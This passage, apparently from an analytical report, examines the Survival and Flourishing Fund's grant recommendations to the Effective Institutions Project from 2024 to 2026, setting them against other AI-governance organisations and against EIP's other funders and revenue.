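SFF's grants could change what EIP does, but they are a small part of the funding SFF recommends. EIP's share was about 1% in 2024 and 2025 and rose above 3% in 2026.

| Round | Recommended for EIP | Total for the round | EIP's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $145,000 | $19.01 million | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $378,000 | $34.33 million | 1.1% |
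| 2026, both Funders | $2,192,000 | $63.64 million | 3.4% |
| 2026, Tallinn only | $469,000 | $34.1 million | 1.4% |
| 2026, Moskovitz only | $1,723,000 | $29.0 million | 5.9% |

The totals for Tallinn and Moskovitz were added up from the entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list. Together they come to $63.1 million, about $500,000 less than SFF expects donors to distribute. Speculation Grants larger than the final recommendations probably explain the gap, as they did in earlier rounds.

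EIP's share of the round hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 if the 2024 figure includes its whole Speculation Grant, since its $210,000 in 2024 was 1.1% of the $19.86 million that SFF expected donors to distribute. EIP got more in 2025 mainly because the round was bigger. Its share of the money recommended by the Freedom Track fell from 4.4% in 2024 ($145,000 of $3.29 million) to 2.5% in 2025 ($356,000 of $13.99 million). A panel with four times as much to give will usually spread it over more applicants, so the smaller share doesn't mean that the Track's panel had lost interest in EIP, though it isn't evidence of growing interest either.

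In 2026 EIP had the fifth-largest total among about 115 entries, $9,000 less than METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. EIP ranked this high because of Moskovitz, whose recommendation for it was his second largest, after $3,011,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. EIP ranked 22nd among Tallinn's recommendations.

Moskovitz's money may have replaced some of Tallinn's, so subtracting it does not show what EIP would have received without him. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was recommended $572,000 from Tallinn in 2025, then $10,000 from Tallinn and $465,000 from Moskovitz in 2026. Tallinn might well have given EIP more than $469,000 if he had been the only Funder.

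### Seven governance organisations

SFF does not label its recommendations by cause, so any comparison with "governance" funding depends on which organisations are included. The seven below all work on how governments and other institutions handle AI or other extreme risks, and SFF recommended grants to all of them in both 2024 and 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning American one, and the Simon Institute works with the United Nations from Geneva. The Oxford China Policy Lab studies China and its technological rivalry with the United States. The AI Policy Institute polls Americans on AI and lobbies for regulation, while The Future Society and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy research and promote AI policy.

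| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, Tallinn only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIP | $145,000 | $378,000 | $2,192,000 | $469,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $219,000 | $719,000 | $1,601,000 | $355,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 | $1,082,000 | $1,079,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 | $1,039,000 | $254,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $183,000 | $572,000 | $475,000 | $10,000 |
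| The Future Society | $97,000 | $336,000 | $469,000 | $192,000 |
| Simon Institute | $364,000 | $400,000 | $281,000 | $281,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | none | none |
| Total without EIP | $2,606,000 | $5,004,000 | $4,947,000 | $2,171,000 |

These amounts include Matching Pledges. EIP ranked sixth of eight in 2024 and seventh in 2025, then first in 2026 by almost $600,000. EIP would have ranked second in 2026 on Tallinn's money alone, well behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

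Pledges make a large difference to the 2025 figures. Without them, EIP had the lowest total, $20,000, and the next-lowest organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had $272,000. In 2026 EIP came first even without its pledge, with $1,856,000 compared with $1,395,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

Widening the group would not change the ranking much. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI policy, received $1,621,000 in 2024 and $772,000 in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, received $756,000 in 2025 and $826,000 in 2026. Adding them would move EIP further down in the first two rounds and leave it first in 2026, though a definition broad enough to include METR would put it second that year.

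EIP's funding jumped in 2026, but the round did not shift towards governance in general. The seven other organisations received 13.7% of the 2024 round, 14.6% of the 2025 round and 7.8% of the 2026 round. Some of that fall is due to the AI Policy Institute, which had the group's largest recommendation in 2025 and none in 2026. But funding for the other six grew by only 47% between 2025 and 2026, while the whole round grew by more than 80%.

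The 2025 panel gave little hint that EIP would later overtake the others by a wide margin. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated an extra $15 million for that round, EIP gained $130,000, less than the $160,000 for The Future Society or the $230,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation.

These comparisons don't account for how much money each organisation needs. A think tank with fifty employees and a project with five may deserve very different sums even if a Recommender values their work equally.

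### Organisations that advise donors or pass money on

EIP also competes with organisations that help donors decide where to give. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which collects donations and makes grants to AI safety projects. Each amount was more than three and a half times EIP's $145,000. Longview received another $700,000 that year through SFF's Initiative Committee. Manifund, a platform that lets selected people give away donors' money, received $90,000, less than EIP.

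All the money that the round recommended for Longview, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Manifund came from the Main Track, whereas only the Freedom Track supported EIP that year. So the Recommenders who backed EIP were probably not trying to support donor advice in general. This fits Mowshowitz's later explanation that he preferred to send money straight to projects. Neither Longview nor the AI Risk Mitigation Fund has an entry in 2025 or 2026.

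### Earlier grants for institutional work

SFF was already supporting other organisations that try to improve institutions when it began funding EIP. It recommended $381,000 for the Simon Institute in the first half of 2022 and $172,000 for fp21 in the first half of 2023. fp21 is a think tank that studies how the US government makes foreign policy and how it could make better use of evidence, which is close to EIP's original idea.

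The Center for Election Science campaigns for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. SFF recommended $44,000 for it in 2020, and it received $437,000 in late 2022 and $96,000 in late 2023. The largest sums went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, under its legal name, Alpenglow Group. It received about $3.6 million over four rounds between 2021 and 2023, some of it from the Future of Life Institute.

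SFF's donors were therefore willing to pay for institutional reform well before 2024. EIP may have been absent from the earlier rounds because it didn't apply, or because the Recommenders preferred groups focused on a single institution or reform. Fp21 tries to change how one government conducts foreign policy, while EIP was still ranking institutions of every kind.

A focus on AI may also have mattered. Fp21 and the Center for Election Science do not appear on the list after 2023, but the Simon Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both work on AI, have had recommendations in every round since. EIP joined them after moving most of its resources to AI governance. These are only a handful of cases, and there is at least one exception. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, received $119,000 in 2024.

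### Is it AI governance?

Outside tallies of SFF's money by cause do not establish which cause EIP belongs to. An unsigned spreadsheet of the 2024 round lists EIP under "Other", but its author marks the topics as guesses. In the spreadsheet, about $15 million goes to AI, $0.6 million to biological risks and $2.7 million to everything else, and many of the smaller grants have no topic. Moving EIP's $210,000 to AI would increase the AI total by 1.4% and reduce the "everything else" total by nearly 8%.

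The guesses are sometimes clearly wrong. Another entry under "Other", for $520,000, has the same amounts from each Track as SFF's recommendation for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI. The spreadsheet also has no category for AI governance. It lists The Future Society under AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab under policy on global catastrophic risks, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience under three topics.

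A more careful tally of the 2025 round, based on the websites of 89 recipients and limited to their work in the previous two years, put AI's share between $28.2 million and $30.6 million. It is a range because some recipients also work on things other than AI, and an analyst could reasonably treat EIP as one of them. This tally, too, combines governance with technical research.

EIP's other backers classify it differently. Founders Pledge presents it as an AI governance organisation, while the Packard Foundation supports it through its democracy programme. Open Philanthropy counts its grant to EIP under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its programme for strengthening the field. EIP's own grants in 2024 suggest a focus on AI. According to Grantable, it gave $25,000 to the consultancy Third Plateau and $17,000 to Rethink Priorities, both for AI governance projects.

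Including EIP made little difference to the seven organisations' total while its grants were small, adding 6% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, but it adds 44% in 2026. Counting EIP in full probably gives a better estimate of what SFF's donors spend on AI governance than leaving it out, because so much of its work concerns AI, but it will overstate the total if EIP uses some of the money for American democracy or other causes.

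### EIP's other income

Until 2026, other funders mattered more to EIP than SFF did. Three foundations have published grants to it.

| Funder | Amount | Awarded | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | no date given | Core support for the "newly established" EIP |
| Open Philanthropy | $400,000 over two years | no date given | AI governance |
| Hewlett Foundation | $350,000 | April 2024 | Revitalizing American Governance |
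| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2024 | Revitalizing American Governance |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2025 | General support |

The Packard Foundation probably made its first grant before EIP became a separate charity, since the grant describes EIP as a global working group. The Hewlett Foundation, where Moss used to work, made the largest identifiable grant of 2024. Hewlett and Packard together gave $500,000 that year for the American governance project, more than twice what came through SFF.

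EIP's tax filings do not publicly identify its donors, so they allow only a rough estimate of SFF's share. If EIP recorded SFF's $210,000 in 2024, the money was about an eighth of that year's revenue of $1,693,304. Hewlett's share would be 21% and Packard's 9%.

Impala also lists a 2024 grant to EIP of more than $610,000, which is larger than any in the table, though no funder provided half of EIP's revenue. The money may have come through a charity that manages donor-advised funds. Such charities often report several donors' gifts to one recipient as a single sum, so the figure could include SFF's $210,000.

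If the unidentified grant was separate, it and the 2024 grants from SFF, Hewlett and Packard add up to at least $1.32 million. Adding all of Open Philanthropy's $400,000 would bring the sum above EIP's total revenue for the year. American charities usually record an unconditional grant in full when the donor promises it, even if it is paid over two years. Open Philanthropy's grant may therefore belong to 2023, when it would account for nearly all of the $435,000 in revenue that Grantable lists for EIP.

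SFF's share in 2025 is harder to estimate because neither Grantable nor Impala has EIP's revenue for that year. Impala lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among EIP's 2025 funders. That foundation hosts SFF's account but also manages money for many other donors, so the payment may be unrelated to SFF. However, at EIP's low matching rate, the Matching Pledge could supply at most a fifth of the money raised under it.

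The unconditional part of the 2026 recommendations is more than EIP's revenue in 2024, and more than all the grants in the table combined. If EIP's other donors gave about $1.48 million, as they apparently did in 2024, money recommended through SFF would make up 56% of its income, or 60% if EIP also collected the whole pledge. The share would be lower if EIP has found new donors since then, or if it spreads the money over several years.

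Most of that would come from Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, so their money had probably already paid for much of EIP's earlier work on AI governance. EIP was set up to advise donors with different interests, and it may now depend on one of them for about half its income.
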